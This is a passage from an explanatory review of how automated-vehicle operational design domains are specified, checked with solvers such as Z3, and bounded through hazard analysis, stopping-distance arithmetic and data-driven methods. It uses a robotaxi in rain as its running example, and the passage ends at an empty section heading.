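Changes to the taxonomy can also change the meaning of an ODD without anyone editing it. Suppose a new edition adds electric scooters. A permissive ODD from the previous year now includes them, although nobody designed the taxi to handle them. A restrictive ODD excludes them, so a search for relevant tests will omit every scenario with a scooter, even if the taxi encounters scooters daily. Since both errors can be dangerous, Connected Places Catapult recommends tying each ODD to one version of the taxonomy and using a migration tool that shows users any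 change in meaning. It also suggests adding an "other" entry at every level, which a company could explicitly include or exclude.

### The taxi's ODD in three forms

Suppose the company also wants the taxi to slow down in rain, which lengthens stopping distances and can weaken its sensors. In prose, the ODD might read:

> The taxi drives on distributor and minor roads that are dry or wet, by day and by night, at up to 50 km/h. It drives in rain up to 10 mm/h, averaged over one minute, but at no more than 30 km/h once the rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h. It does not drive while snow is falling.

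As structured attributes, it looks like this:

| Attribute | Heading in the taxonomy | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Scenery | Distributor road, minor road |
| Road surface | Scenery | Dry, wet |
| Rainfall (one-minute average) | Environmental conditions | 0 to 10 mm/h |
| Snowfall | Environmental conditions | None |
| Light | Environmental conditions | Day, night and anything between |
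| Speed of the taxi | Dynamic elements | 0 to 50 km/h |

The table is easier to check than the prose, but it omits the rule about slowing down in rain. Khastgir acknowledges this weakness of checklists. In one of his examples, a company allows motorways only when it is not raining, a condition that only the text version can express.

Logical constraints can express it too. Let $a$ be the road type, $g$ the surface, $r$ the rainfall and $n$ the snowfall in mm/h, and $v$ the speed in km/h. The taxi is inside its ODD when

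$$
\begin{aligned}
& a \in \{\text{distributor}, \text{minor}\} \;\wedge\; g \in \{\text{dry}, \text{wet}\} \\
\wedge\; & 0 \le r \le 10 \;\wedge\; n = 0 \;\wedge\; 0 \le v \le 50 \\
\wedge\; & (r > 2.5 \Rightarrow v \le 30).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the conditional rule. If the taxi is doing 45 km/h in rain of 4 mm/h, it satisfies every row of the table but breaks the last line, so it is outside the ODD until it slows to 30. (Osborne and Hawkins would move the last line to a separate list of safety requirements.)

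None of the three forms mentions fog. A reader of the prose has to guess whether fog is allowed, and a reader of the table needs to know whether the table is permissive or restrictive. The formula has no term for fog, so it can be satisfied in any amount of fog. A company that prefers the restrictive rule therefore has to add constraints to the formula for fog and every other attribute it wants to exclude.

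Conditional rules also make it harder to select tests. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of a vehicle that may not turn right at roundabouts. A search that rejects every scenario labelled with both "right turn" and "roundabout" will also reject one in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later turns left at a roundabout, so engineers could miss an important test. The same problem arises if the taxi drives at 45 km/h and slows to 30 when rain begins. The labels include both the higher speed and the rain, although the taxi never breaks the rule.

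The formula also describes only a single moment. ISO's example of two minutes of heavy rain depends on how long the rain has lasted, so the company would need another attribute for duration. Shakeri left both conditional statements and time intervals out of his formalisation and deferred them to future languages.

Copying an ODD from one form to another can also change it. Khastgir's checklist for the Olympic Park trial limits the depth of snow and standing water on the road, but the text version of the same ODD does not. Another of his examples permits curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. He presumably meant a curvature below 1/500 per metre, or a radius above 500 metres. A human reader can work this out, but software would apply the limit as written.

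### Languages for people and machines

Andreas Richter, who is in charge of ODDs at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, warned in an interview with James (2023), *Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles' approach to ODD definition*, that if developers and authorities work from different versions of an ODD, the authority may approve something other than what the developers built. He said that ODD documents were often readable only by humans, and that most standards still concentrated on the taxonomy. He wanted one definition that both people and machines could interpret without translation.

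Irvine and colleagues had proposed a compromise in 2021, in the first of two papers on a two-level language. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the first paper provides a structured text format and the second a machine-readable version based on it. The "we allow" and "we do not allow" sentences in PAS 1883 show roughly how structured text can work, since a regulator can read them and their fixed pattern is regular enough for a program to process. *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021) added the second level. This level determines whether the ODD includes any given situation, allows both permissive and restrictive constraints, and extends to uncertainty and acceptable risk. Its semantics are based on SQL, the database query language, so an ODD works rather like a query that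 selects the permitted situations.

The industry now has a common format for ODDs, OpenODD 1.0.0, which ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers, tool vendors and research institutes, released on 3 April 2025 after a project that began in August 2022. Its core data model defines how taxonomies, conditions and ODDs relate to one another, independently of any file format. The standard explains how to write the model in YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), in spreadsheets, or in the language of ASAM's scenario standard, so that a program can convert one into another. The same model can describe the operational domain, the target operational domain and the current operational domain, which should make them easier to compare.

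An author builds an ODD from modules. *Define an ODD Module*, a guide to one editor for the format, describes the steps. The author names a module, adds sections that include or exclude conditions, joins the conditions in each section with AND or OR, and picks the attributes from an imported taxonomy. The taxi company could have one module for roads and another for weather, and give each to the team that knows the subject best.

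OpenODD does not specify which taxonomy to import. Richter described this as an advantage at an ASAM seminar in March 2026, where he presented Volkswagen's own taxonomy and the software that checks modules against it (Iggulden, 2026, *Interoperability and cross-domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026*). The flexibility helps companies with unusual vehicles, but two companies can write valid OpenODD files with different attributes, and a city would still have to work out whether one company's "wet" means the same as the other's "damp". At the same seminar, speakers complained that people interpret ASAM's specifications inconsistently, and SAE described its work with ASAM on a separate ODD taxonomy, J3259.

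Metrics are another gap. The concept that preceded the standard covered metrics and uncertainty, and was supposed to let users calculate how often a vehicle encounters particular attribute values and how an ODD grows or shrinks over time. ASAM's summary of version 1.0.0 mentions neither, and concentrates on the data model and the formats. According to the ASAM concept paper, safety engineers also wanted to derive a catalogue of situations for hazard identification from the formal ODD, at least partly automatically. The summary lists safety analysis among the standard's applications, but the data model only provides input for a tool that would derive such a catalogue, and someone still has to build that tool.

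A company can also use a general-purpose configuration language. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses part of ISO's taxonomy in Pkl, which Apple developed for managing software settings. Every attribute has a type and often a permitted range. For example, the software rejects any lane width outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default, so an ODD author who forgets to choose left or right gets an error, as a safety engineer would want. Skoglund and colleagues call their ODD restrictive because its author must state parameters explicitly, but lane width defaults to 2.7 metres if the author never considers it. Defaults save work but seem risky for attributes that matter to safety.

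### How VeriODD checks a situation

A machine-readable ODD lets software check whether the current operational domain $c$ is within the ODD $D$, written $c \in D$. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automates this by translating YAML into input for Z3, an SMT solver. Engineers previously did this translation by hand, which was slow and error-prone. An SMT solver determines whether any values could make a set of logical and arithmetical statements all true at once.

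The example is a parking assistant, and the tool handles it in six steps:

1. The user enters the ODD in YAML, in three modules. The supported conditions are a length of more than 12 metres and a curve. The unsupported conditions are a surface with puddles or snow, combined with a location on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The third module requires the supported conditions and rules out the unsupported ones.
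2. A parser turns the text into a tree. The tool walks through the tree and writes each module as a function in SMT-LIB, the solver's input language. It also writes a version in ordinary logical notation for people to review.
3. The user enters the current situation: a length of 13 metres, a curve, a snow-covered surface, and a location on the shoulder.
4. The tool turns each of these facts into a statement that the solver must treat as true.
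5. The user chooses which modules to check and whether to include the situation. The tool joins the pieces into one script.
6. Z3 runs the script and returns SAT, if some values satisfy everything, or UNSAT, if none do.

Let $\ell$ be the length in metres, $k$ the statement that there is a curve, $g$ the surface and $p$ the location. The third module is then

$$
(\ell > 12 \wedge k) \;\wedge\; \neg\big(g \in \{\text{puddle}, \text{snow}\} \wedge p \in \{\text{shoulder}, \text{partly in lane}\}\big).
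$$

The situation satisfies the first bracket, because 13 is more than 12 and there is a curve. It also satisfies everything inside the second bracket, which the formula negates, so the whole expression is false. Z3 returns UNSAT, which means the vehicle is outside its ODD. If the user selects only the module of supported conditions, Z3 returns SAT.

The user can also leave out the situation and check the ODD alone. Z3 then searches for any situation that satisfies the ODD. This catches contradictions, such as an ODD that requires rain to be both above 10 mm/h and below 5 mm/h. It would not catch a mistake that shrinks the ODD to a single unusual combination of conditions, because Z3 returns SAT if even one situation satisfies the ODD.

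The formula also permits some odd situations. Snow rules out parking only at the two listed locations, so a snowy space anywhere else is inside the ODD. Ice on the shoulder is also inside, because the list of surfaces includes puddles and snow but not ice. The manufacturer may have intended this or forgotten about ice, and the solver cannot determine which.

Missing information could be more dangerous. If the vehicle cannot identify the surface, the description of the situation has no entry for it. Z3 can then return SAT by setting the surface to "dry", and the user may conclude that the vehicle is inside its ODD when it is on snow. A safer check would test whether the known facts are compatible with being outside the ODD. If Z3 returned UNSAT, the vehicle would be inside its ODD whatever the surface was. This is not one of the two checks that Rafie and colleagues describe, but it would need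 only one extra negation.

Rafie and colleagues evaluated the tool in three ways. First, they ran it on the parking example from start to finish, and they report that it also worked as intended on a carmaker's confidential material, which outsiders cannot inspect. Second, they wrote 145 tests that compare the translators' output with the expected text. These tests are good evidence that the translation is consistent, but they can't catch errors in the expected text itself. (In the paper's printed SMT-LIB listing, a misplaced bracket breaks the third module, but its logical version is correct.) Third, they checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against a small ODD and against one with 1,000 variables. The total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, as expected when each gets a fresh solver. This result is encouraging for sorting through recorded drives, but it doesn't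 establish that the tool is fast enough to run in a moving vehicle, where each answer has a deadline.

### Reasons for the limits

An ODD can pass all these checks and still be unusable. Connected Places Catapult suggests that a reasonable ODD should contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. An ODD that includes multi-lane highways but excludes being overtaken would pass a solver's consistency check, but it fails this test because another driver may overtake at any time.

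A description can also be well formed without giving a reason for any of its limits. The ODD for the Olympic Park trial allows rain up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s, and Khastgir does not explain either figure. ISO asks companies that add an attribute to justify its position in the taxonomy, but lets the manufacturer decide the boundary of the ODD. Skoglund and colleagues come closer to what a reviewer would need, because they want version control to record the rationale and approval for every change, and an analysis of how the change affects safety. But the language cannot supply the rationale, and an entry as vague as "improved performance" would technically meet the requirement to record one.

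If someone changed the taxi's rain limit from 10 to 40 mm/h, the file would still be valid and Z3 would still find situations that satisfy it. To find out whether 40 is safe, a reviewer would need the hazard analysis or the test results behind the number.

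## Setting the boundary by safety analysis

Engineers can justify a limit by starting from an accident and working back to the conditions that make it likely. Suppose the company wants to extend the taxi's ODD to faster roads, where it would drive at 70 km/h. The company also wants to relax the rule that slows the taxi to 30 km/h whenever rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h, because passengers complain about it. With either change, the taxi might hit a pedestrian who steps into a wet road, so the engineers have to work out how fast it can go and still stop in time.

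### Why speed and rain need a joint limit

If the taxi is travelling at speed $v$, takes time $\tau$ to react and then brakes at a constant rate $a$, it stops after a distance of

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Assume a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, with braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The stopping distances are then:

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 31 m |
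| 70 km/h | 41 m | 57 m |

Assume also that in heavy rain the taxi can reliably detect a pedestrian only 40 m ahead. At 50 km/h it stops 9 m short of the pedestrian. At 70 km/h it would still be travelling at about 42 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. Setting $d$ to 40 m and solving for $v$ gives a maximum speed of 16 m/s, or about 58 km/h.

On a dry day the taxi might detect a pedestrian 80 m ahead, which makes 70 km/h acceptable. The company would therefore like to allow 70 km/h in dry weather and 50 km/h in heavy rain. It cannot do this with one limit for speed and another for rain. Two separate limits describe a rectangle, and any rectangle that contains both of these combinations also contains 70 km/h in heavy rain. To exclude that corner, the company would have to give up either heavy rain or 70 km/h altogether. What it needs is a joint boundary,

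$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a(r)} \le R(r),$$

where $r$ is the rainfall, $a(r)$ the braking available in that rain and $R(r)$ the detection range. In the written ODD this would probably become a conditional rule with a few steps. Negotiators at the UN also linked these quantities when they discussed higher speeds for automated lane keeping in autumn 2021. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their work covered forward detection ranges and ways to adapt speed when braking or detection is impaired.

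The 40 m detection range cannot be the reason for the old 30 km/h rule, because by the same arithmetic the taxi stops from that speed in about 13 m on a wet road. A better reason might be to let the taxi stop for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars 15 m ahead. But the taxi could not stop in time for that pedestrian from 50 km/h on a dry road either, so the company should perhaps apply the rule near parked cars instead of in rain.

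The result depends on the 40 m detection range, which has to hold for the pedestrians who are hardest to detect, such as someone in a dark coat at night. Everyone also has to mean the same thing by "heavy rain". Khastgir's heavy band starts at 7.6 mm/h, while a poster from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, gives "at least 20 mm/h" as an example specification. If testers measured the range at 8 mm/h and someone else applied it to rain of 20 mm/h, the calculation would look sound, but the taxi might not stop in time.

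The company could avoid this problem by setting a limit on the rain's effect instead of on the rain itself. Connected Places Catapult says weather can be described either by physical properties, such as droplet size and intensity, or by its effects. A rule that the taxi must always be able to stop within its current detection range would follow directly from the hazard, and it would also cover fog and a muddy lens. However, no weather forecast includes the taxi's detection range, so the booking software would still need a limit in millimetres per hour, and the company may well want both.

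Stopping in time also isn't enough if the taxi ends up somewhere dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes that an ODD should end where the vehicle can no longer reach an adequate minimal risk condition. In its example, a vehicle comes to roadworks that its ADS cannot handle, and a remote operator guides it through. If the radio link fails halfway, the operator has lost control and the ADS is outside its ODD, so neither can be relied on to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. An earlier simulation by several of the same researchers suggests that braking in a straight line is not an adequate solution, because under their assumptions it was unsafe on a city street with another vehicle following.

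### Tracing a hazard back to ODD attributes

The engineers thought of rain because everyone knows that wet roads are slippery. To find less obvious conditions, they need a more systematic way to trace a hazard to the attributes that contribute to it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes one and applies it to automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car finds a space by itself.

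The analysis begins with an ability graph, a diagram that breaks down what the car has to do into smaller abilities and links each one to the parts of the environment it depends on. For example, detecting an obstacle depends on weather, illumination, the angle of the sun and the surrounding infrastructure. The graph gives the broad classes of the ODD but not yet their measurable attributes.

The next step is HARA, which supplies the hazards. For each hazard, engineers identify the events that lead to it and the harmful events that follow. They then build a fault tree, which works back from the hazard through combinations of causes. An algorithm takes an event, looks up its causes and joins them with AND (all are needed) or OR (any one is enough). It repeats this for each cause until it reaches events that it cannot break down any further, and the operating conditions attached to those events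 become ODD attributes. For the hazard of failing to detect an object adequately, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list these conditions:

| Event | Conditions that become ODD attributes |
|---|---|
| An object is present | Open or closed car park; drivers and pedestrians |
| The car detects the object | Rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle, curves and slopes, the car's speed |
| The car brakes | Wet, snow-covered or gravelly surface; the car's speed |
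| The car collides with something ahead | Drivers and pedestrians; the car's speed |

The car's speed is in three of the four rows, which fits the stopping-distance calculation. Rain can both hide the pedestrian and make the road slippery. Because the same rain can cause late detection and weak braking, an analyst who treated them as independent would underestimate how often they occur together.

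The fault tree gives the attributes but not their limits. To set the limits, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide each attribute into bands that follow AVSC's published guidance. Heavy rain starts at 7.7 mm/h, the densest fog means visibility below 60 m, and high speed starts at 60 km/h, which a car is unlikely to reach in a car park. Together, the rain bands cover every amount from zero upwards, so they exclude nothing by themselves. Someone still has to decide which bands are acceptable, and the researchers use decision trees fitted to simulated drives to tighten the limits.

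They have built a prototype, Open-DSC, which supports these steps, and have run the parking example in a driving simulator with changing weather. This shows that an engineer can follow the method from a hazard to a list of attributes, but they did not test whether the list is better than one an experienced engineer would write unaided. The algorithm also takes the events and their causes as given, so the fault tree will not include low sun reflecting off a wet floor if nobody thinks of it.

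### Adapting the description to the analysis

Engineers might be less likely to overlook a cause if they started from a good description of the environment. The ISO taxonomy could serve as a starting point, but it is general because it has to cover every kind of vehicle and safety work. In their position paper *A pledge for safety-aware operational environment analysis*, Hillen and Reich (2023) argue that no single description can suit all of these activities. Most existing descriptions of public traffic are meant for testing, and a hazard analyst needs different information. They recommend using guide words to adapt a general description to a particular analysis, which they think has advantages over relying purely on data.

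Guide words are prompts that engineers apply to each part of a system in turn. In a HAZOP study, a long-established method from the process industries, they include "more", "less", "late" and "none". A team applying "late" to a taxi's braking would ask what happens if the taxi brakes a second too late.

In *From Abstract to Action*, Hillen, Reich and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a method and tried it with the Japanese company Hitachi. Engineers turn the qualities that a good HARA should have into guide questions, then go through the taxonomy with these questions to refine it. For the taxi, one such quality might be that each situation is detailed enough to rate controllability. The corresponding question would be "What could make it harder for other people to avoid the taxi?" Applying this question to "wet surface", an engineer might add wet tram rails, on which a cyclist can't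 easily swerve.

In the case study, the researchers adapted the ISO taxonomy for a HARA of a small autonomous delivery vehicle at urban junctions and compared the result with the original. Industry experts said in interviews that the adapted version gave their search a better structure. The questions also revealed critical elements of a situation that the general taxonomy had missed. The second finding is more persuasive, since people often like a structured method whether or not it helps them find anything. But it comes from one vehicle and one kind of road layout, and Hillen and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees complete coverage.

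The output is a better list of situations for the hazard analysis, not a set of limits. An engineer would use it before building the fault tree, so that they can consider "wet tram rails" as a possible cause.

About seven in ten entries in Czarnecki's catalogue of hazardous conditions came from recordings rather than the initial pass with guide words, which suggests how much guide words can miss. A typical engineering team would probably miss at least as many, because Czarnecki had help from language models and his method calls for a far more detailed description of the environment than the ODD standards contain. Guide words are most useful for organising what people already partly know, and engineers need recordings to find the other conditions.

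His catalogue also shows why finding a condition does not settle where the boundary goes. New York's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018, and smoke sometimes rises from the cover for minutes beforehand. A company there could reasonably require its taxis to recognise the smoke and keep away, while one in a newly built suburb might spend the effort elsewhere. Czarnecki acknowledges that for many rare conditions there are no statistics on how often they occur, and that severity is hard to rate without a more specific scenario. Engineers often have to rely on judgment and broad categories.

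### Starting with a coarse description

Osborne and Hawkins rejected the idea of listing everything at the start, even if a more detailed description helps engineers find hazards. Analysts would have to record every object the system could ever meet, along with properties such as its size, colour and texture. For a person, they would have to record height, age and clothing, and for a cabinet, whether it is perfectly rectangular.

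They object both to the length of the list and to what engineers do with it. Once "office chair, blue, five castors" is in the description, someone is likely to require the system to detect and classify it. The designers may then build abilities the system doesn't need for safety, and may fit the training data too closely to the listed objects. Early in a project, nobody knows which of these details contribute to a hazard, so the team can't put its effort where the risk is.

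The proposed alternative is a spiral process with four repeating steps. Engineers make design decisions, update the description of the operating context, carry out a safety analysis, and then write or revise the safety requirements. In the last step, they also define a reduced domain for conditions in which the system can continue only under restrictions. Each new design decision, such as the choice of a sensor, starts another round, and engineers expand the description only where an analysis shows they need to.

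Osborne and Hawkins used this process on a robot that delivers small packages around a university building. Their first description contained only rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with rooms divided into walls, floors and doors. A HAZOP study and an analysis of the robot's decisions produced requirements to keep a safe distance from obstacles and to detect moving objects within a set range. The HAZOP also showed that the available sensors might have difficulty with some stationary objects. The team added a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container to the description only after this finding.

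The team then tested the chosen sensors on these objects in a laboratory, under different levels, angles and colour temperatures of light. No single sensor detected all three objects under every lighting condition. The team therefore listed the minimum sensing equipment that must work when there is no light, and identified the combinations of darkness and equipment failure that would put the robot outside its domain. These limits can be traced to the test results, so an inspector could check why a dark corridor is acceptable only while certain sensors are working.

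The example is encouraging but small. An office has walls and a known set of furniture, and the robot can stop almost anywhere. Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have applied the method only to this example, that they built the models by hand, and that no one has yet integrated it with ordinary safety engineering.

A coarse start also has a risk, because the analysis may not reveal that a detail is missing. The team identified the transparent container in its HAZOP because the participants knew that sensors have trouble with transparent objects. Such foresight is harder to rely on for a taxi on open streets, whose sensors may fail in ways that nobody has yet discovered. The method is probably still better than the exhaustive list, which could miss the same kinds of details and would take much more work.

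### The operating context stage of SACE

York also publishes guidance on a full safety process, which takes a similar iterative approach. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages, the first of which is about the operating context. They use York's term "operational domain model" and note that for autonomous cars people often call it the ODD. The stage has four activities:

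1. Define what the system can do autonomously. A delivery robot, for example, may depend on a person to load its packages.
2. Define the operational domain model, then validate both its scope and its level of detail.
3. Define the operating scenarios that can occur within that model and validate them too, through expert review, simulation and comparison with data from the field.
4. Use the results to fill in a template for this part of the safety case.

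The template's main claim is that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. To support it, a company has to show that it has identified every element of the environment that could affect safety, described each one in enough detail, and found all the relevant scenarios. The validation reports serve as evidence. A reviewer would therefore expect a record of why the company believes its description is good enough, which an ODD file doesn't normally contain.

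The guidance gives examples of how much detail is needed. If a robot's model contains only "door", the engineers may overlook translucent doors, which some sensors, such as lidar, cannot detect. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults, because the difference affects safety. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that too much detail creates so many combinations that nobody can analyse them all. They offer no rule for setting the level of detail, and expect engineers to revise it as they learn more.

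The template calls for complete identification of the relevant scenarios, although according to the rest of the guidance, nobody can list them exhaustively for an urban street. An assessor would have to decide whether the list is complete enough, and two assessors could easily disagree. The guidance, first issued in 2022 and revised in July 2026, still refers to planned case studies that will provide fuller examples.

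### Starting from the purpose of the vehicle

Hazard analysis can show which conditions to exclude, but a company that only excluded conditions would eventually have no service to run. It also has to know which conditions the service needs to cover. In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) begin with these needs, using use cases that describe what the vehicle is for.

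The work was part of a project involving Volvo Cars, Zenuity and other companies and institutes. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the project's public report, explains how the parts of the work fit together. In one use case, a driver takes a truck from a terminal to the highway, where the ADS takes over until the truck nears the end of the ODD. Engineers collect all the operating conditions involved and sort them into two groups. Internal conditions, such as top speed or the time a driver needs to take back control, concern the ADS and its user, and come from the use case or from studies of users. Engineers have to model external conditions, such as weather and traffic, and estimate them from representative data.

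The engineers then write an ODD that includes every condition the use case requires. They derive the safety requirements from this ODD and the safety goals in the risk assessment, and test the ADS against those requirements. The resulting ODD has the same structure as the use cases, so people can compare it with a new use case. It also limits what the safety case must cover. If the ODD excludes snow, the company need not argue that the taxi drives safely in snow, but it must show that the taxi will stay out of it. Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe four general strategies for keeping a vehicle inside its ODD.

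Their paper works through two example dimensions of an ODD, and the project developed its methods on use cases for trucks and cars. Neither is a trial of the method on a complete ODD, and Warg cautions that the project's methods are incomplete.

Osborne and Hawkins think that this approach has things backwards. As they read it, the main purpose of the ODD is to confine the safety analysis to what is necessary, which works only if the model of the operating conditions is complete and correct. They would let the model be as coarse as the analysis allows and insist that the analysis be complete. Their concern is reasonable, because a hazard that the model omits would also be missing from an analysis confined to that model. But the two approaches answer different questions, and the taxi company needs both answers. In the notation used earlier, $T$ is the set of conditions in the city and service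 where the operator wants to deploy, $D$ is the ODD, and $S$ is the set of conditions in which the taxi drives safely enough. The company is looking for a $D$ such that

$$T \subseteq D \subseteq S.$$

Use cases help establish $T$, and hazard analysis helps establish $S$. Suppose the service has to reach a hospital by a 70 km/h road in all weathers, but the stopping-distance calculation shows that 70 km/h is unsafe in heavy rain. Then $T$ is not inside $S$, and no choice of $D$ will work. Before the service starts, the company has to improve the taxi, find a slower route or tell the hospital that the service will stop in heavy rain.

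*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren, 2026) uses the ODD more narrowly, to make sure that the models and assumptions behind the earlier steps of its safety argument hold. On this view, if an argument assumes braking of at least 4 m/s², the ODD has to exclude surfaces too slippery to allow that braking.

### Whether the reasoning is circular

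One objection to all these methods is that they are circular. They are meant to derive the ODD from a hazard analysis, but a hazard analysis needs an ODD as input, since nobody can rate how often the taxi meets pedestrians without knowing where it drives.

SACE has this problem. Hawkins and colleagues define the operational domain model as the scope within which engineers can demonstrate that the system is acceptably safe. Engineers produce the model in the first stage, but they need it to identify hazardous scenarios, which they do only in the second. They therefore cannot know in the first stage whether the model meets its definition.

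York's reply is that the first version is a draft. The engineers analyse it, change it and analyse it again. SACE allows later activities to enlarge the domain as well as reduce it, and separate guidance from the University of York adds that if a company cannot show that its vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions, it may have to restrict them further. If $H(D)$ is the part of an ODD that the analysis finds unsafe and the engineers cannot fix, a round that only removes conditions can be written as

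$$D_{k+1} = D_k \setminus H(D_k).$$

Each round starts from a definite ODD and produces a definite result, so the reasoning is not circular. The process must also end if there are finitely many combinations of conditions and the engineers only remove combinations.

This answers the logical objection, but the end of the process shows only that the latest analysis found nothing more to remove. $D$ may still extend outside $S$. If the ODD has no attribute for glare, further rounds will not exclude glare until someone thinks of it. The final ODD also depends on the first draft. A company whose draft excludes tramlines may never ask whether its taxi could cross them safely, and so may give up half the city centre unnecessarily.

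Removing a condition can also create a hazard. Suppose the company's first draft allows 70 km/h in any rain. The analysis shows that the taxi cannot stop in time, so the second draft limits it to 50 km/h in heavy rain. But human drivers on the faster roads may still be doing 70 km/h and could hit the taxi from behind. A third draft excludes those roads in heavy rain, and the taxi now needs a way to leave them when a cloudburst starts. An analysis of the first draft alone would not have revealed the risk of a rear-end collision or the need to leave the road.

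*A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (Birch, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) identifies a related problem with tight limits. The paper, written for the automotive consortium MISRA, builds a safety argument around whether a feature is active and whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. For a feature that drives in traffic jams, one of the example claims is that common, predictable conditions will not regularly force it to return control to the driver. A rain limit of 1 mm/h might make the taxi safer while it is driving, but in a rainy city the taxi would often have to pull over, with some risk each time.

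The ESPLANADE project offers a different way to reduce the circularity. Warg argues that listing driving situations for an ordinary HARA is unmanageable and unnecessary for an ADS, because there are too many situations and the ADS changes their ratings through its own decisions, such as slowing down near a school. In the project's method, engineers start with a budget for how often each severity of harm may occur. They then divide all possible incidents into types, such as collisions with pedestrians, and set a safety goal for each type. This does not require listing roads or weather, so engineers can set the goals before defining the ODD.

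This is an advantage because the total acceptable risk stays the same when the ODD changes, but some dependence on the ODD remains. Engineers still have to estimate what share of pedestrian collisions would be fatal, which depends heavily on speed. They also have to show that the taxi meets its goals, which they can only do for particular operating conditions. The reasoning is less circular, and the circularity begins after the company has decided how much harm it will tolerate, which makes it harder to adjust the target to suit the taxi.

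Whichever approach a company chooses, it has to repeat the analysis when something changes. Osborne and Hawkins require a reassessment of every other part of the operating context whenever one part changes. If a new sensor extends the taxi's detection range in heavy rain from 40 m to 60 m, the taxi can stop from 70 km/h with about 3 m to spare. The engineers could then raise the speed limit in rain, but they would have to revisit the excluded roads, the exposure ratings, the fault trees that include rain and the tests near the old limit. If they miss one of these, part of the safety case will be out of date.

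## Setting the boundary from data and measured performance

The stopping-distance calculation is based on the assumption that the taxi can detect a pedestrian 40 m ahead in heavy rain. Engineers have to measure this distance because it depends on what a trained neural network has learned, which they cannot determine by reasoning about hazards. Several research groups have tried to infer the whole boundary of an ODD from measurements.

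### Drawing the line where the risk becomes too high

In 2020 Lee and colleagues proposed setting the ODD boundary according to assessed risk. A patent by four of them, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, criticises the usual practice at the time, in which a company chose an area for business reasons, mapped it, ran some basic tests and sent out vehicles with safety drivers. The company then claimed the whole area as its ODD, however often the drivers had intervened.

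The inventors instead divide the map into road segments, estimate how common each type of object is on each segment, and evaluate the ADS against this data in different weather. For a given route in weather $w$, the risk is

$$R(w) = \sum_{o} s_o \, e_o \, f_o(w),$$

where $s_o$ is the severity of failing to react properly to object type $o$, $e_o$ is how common that type is on the route, and $f_o(w)$ is the likelihood of failure. The ODD contains the combinations of place and weather in which even the riskiest route stays below a threshold, which may be a sum of money.

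Suppose the taxi meets four crossing pedestrians and ten traffic cones per trip, with a severity of 100 for failing with a pedestrian and 1 for failing with a cone. In dry weather it fails with one pedestrian in 100,000 and one cone in 1,000, so the risk per trip is 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.014. In heavy rain it fails with one pedestrian in 10,000, and the risk rises to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With a threshold of 0.03, the route is inside the ODD in dry weather but outside it in heavy rain.

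The sum can also hide a serious weakness. If the taxi meets a wheelchair user once in a thousand trips and fails in one of every ten such encounters, this adds only 0.01 to the risk. The dry route still passes, although no one would accept that failure rate on its own.

*An empirical analysis to assess the operational design domain* applies a risk measure to cars with lane-keeping systems, and adds a subjective measure based on drivers' behaviour, trust and awareness of the situation. The subjective measure makes sense for a car with a supervising driver, because the driver may expect the system to do more than its manual describes.

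### Learning limits from simulated drives

Decision trees produce limits that people can read. An algorithm takes drives labelled safe or unsafe and tries every possible cut-off for each attribute. It keeps the cut-off that best separates safe drives from unsafe ones, then repeats the process within each resulting group. If most of the taxi's failures happened in rain above 8 mm/h and at more than 55 km/h, the tree would give the rule "above 8 mm/h, drive at no more than 55 km/h". This rule limits rain and speed jointly, which the stopping-distance calculation showed was necessary.

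Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive the attributes from a hazard analysis, then use such trees on simulated drives of their parking system. Some of the published rules are strange. When the sun angle is above 0.19, one rule puts the car outside its ODD at any speed over 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if rain is no more than 1.84 cm/h. At 60 km/h in light rain, the car is therefore both inside and outside its ODD. The first rule may be meant to apply only up to 56.64 km/h, but then the car could drive at 60 km/h and not at 50.

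In heavier rain at the same high speeds, the car is inside its ODD when the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside when it is higher. The paper's table of attributes measures fog by visibility in metres, so clearer air would take the car out of its ODD. The tree seems more likely to have fitted chance patterns in a small number of drives than to have found a real reason for this limit. Engineers could prevent some of these errors by rejecting any rule that allows a condition but forbids a milder version of it.

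### Building a domain from recorded conditions

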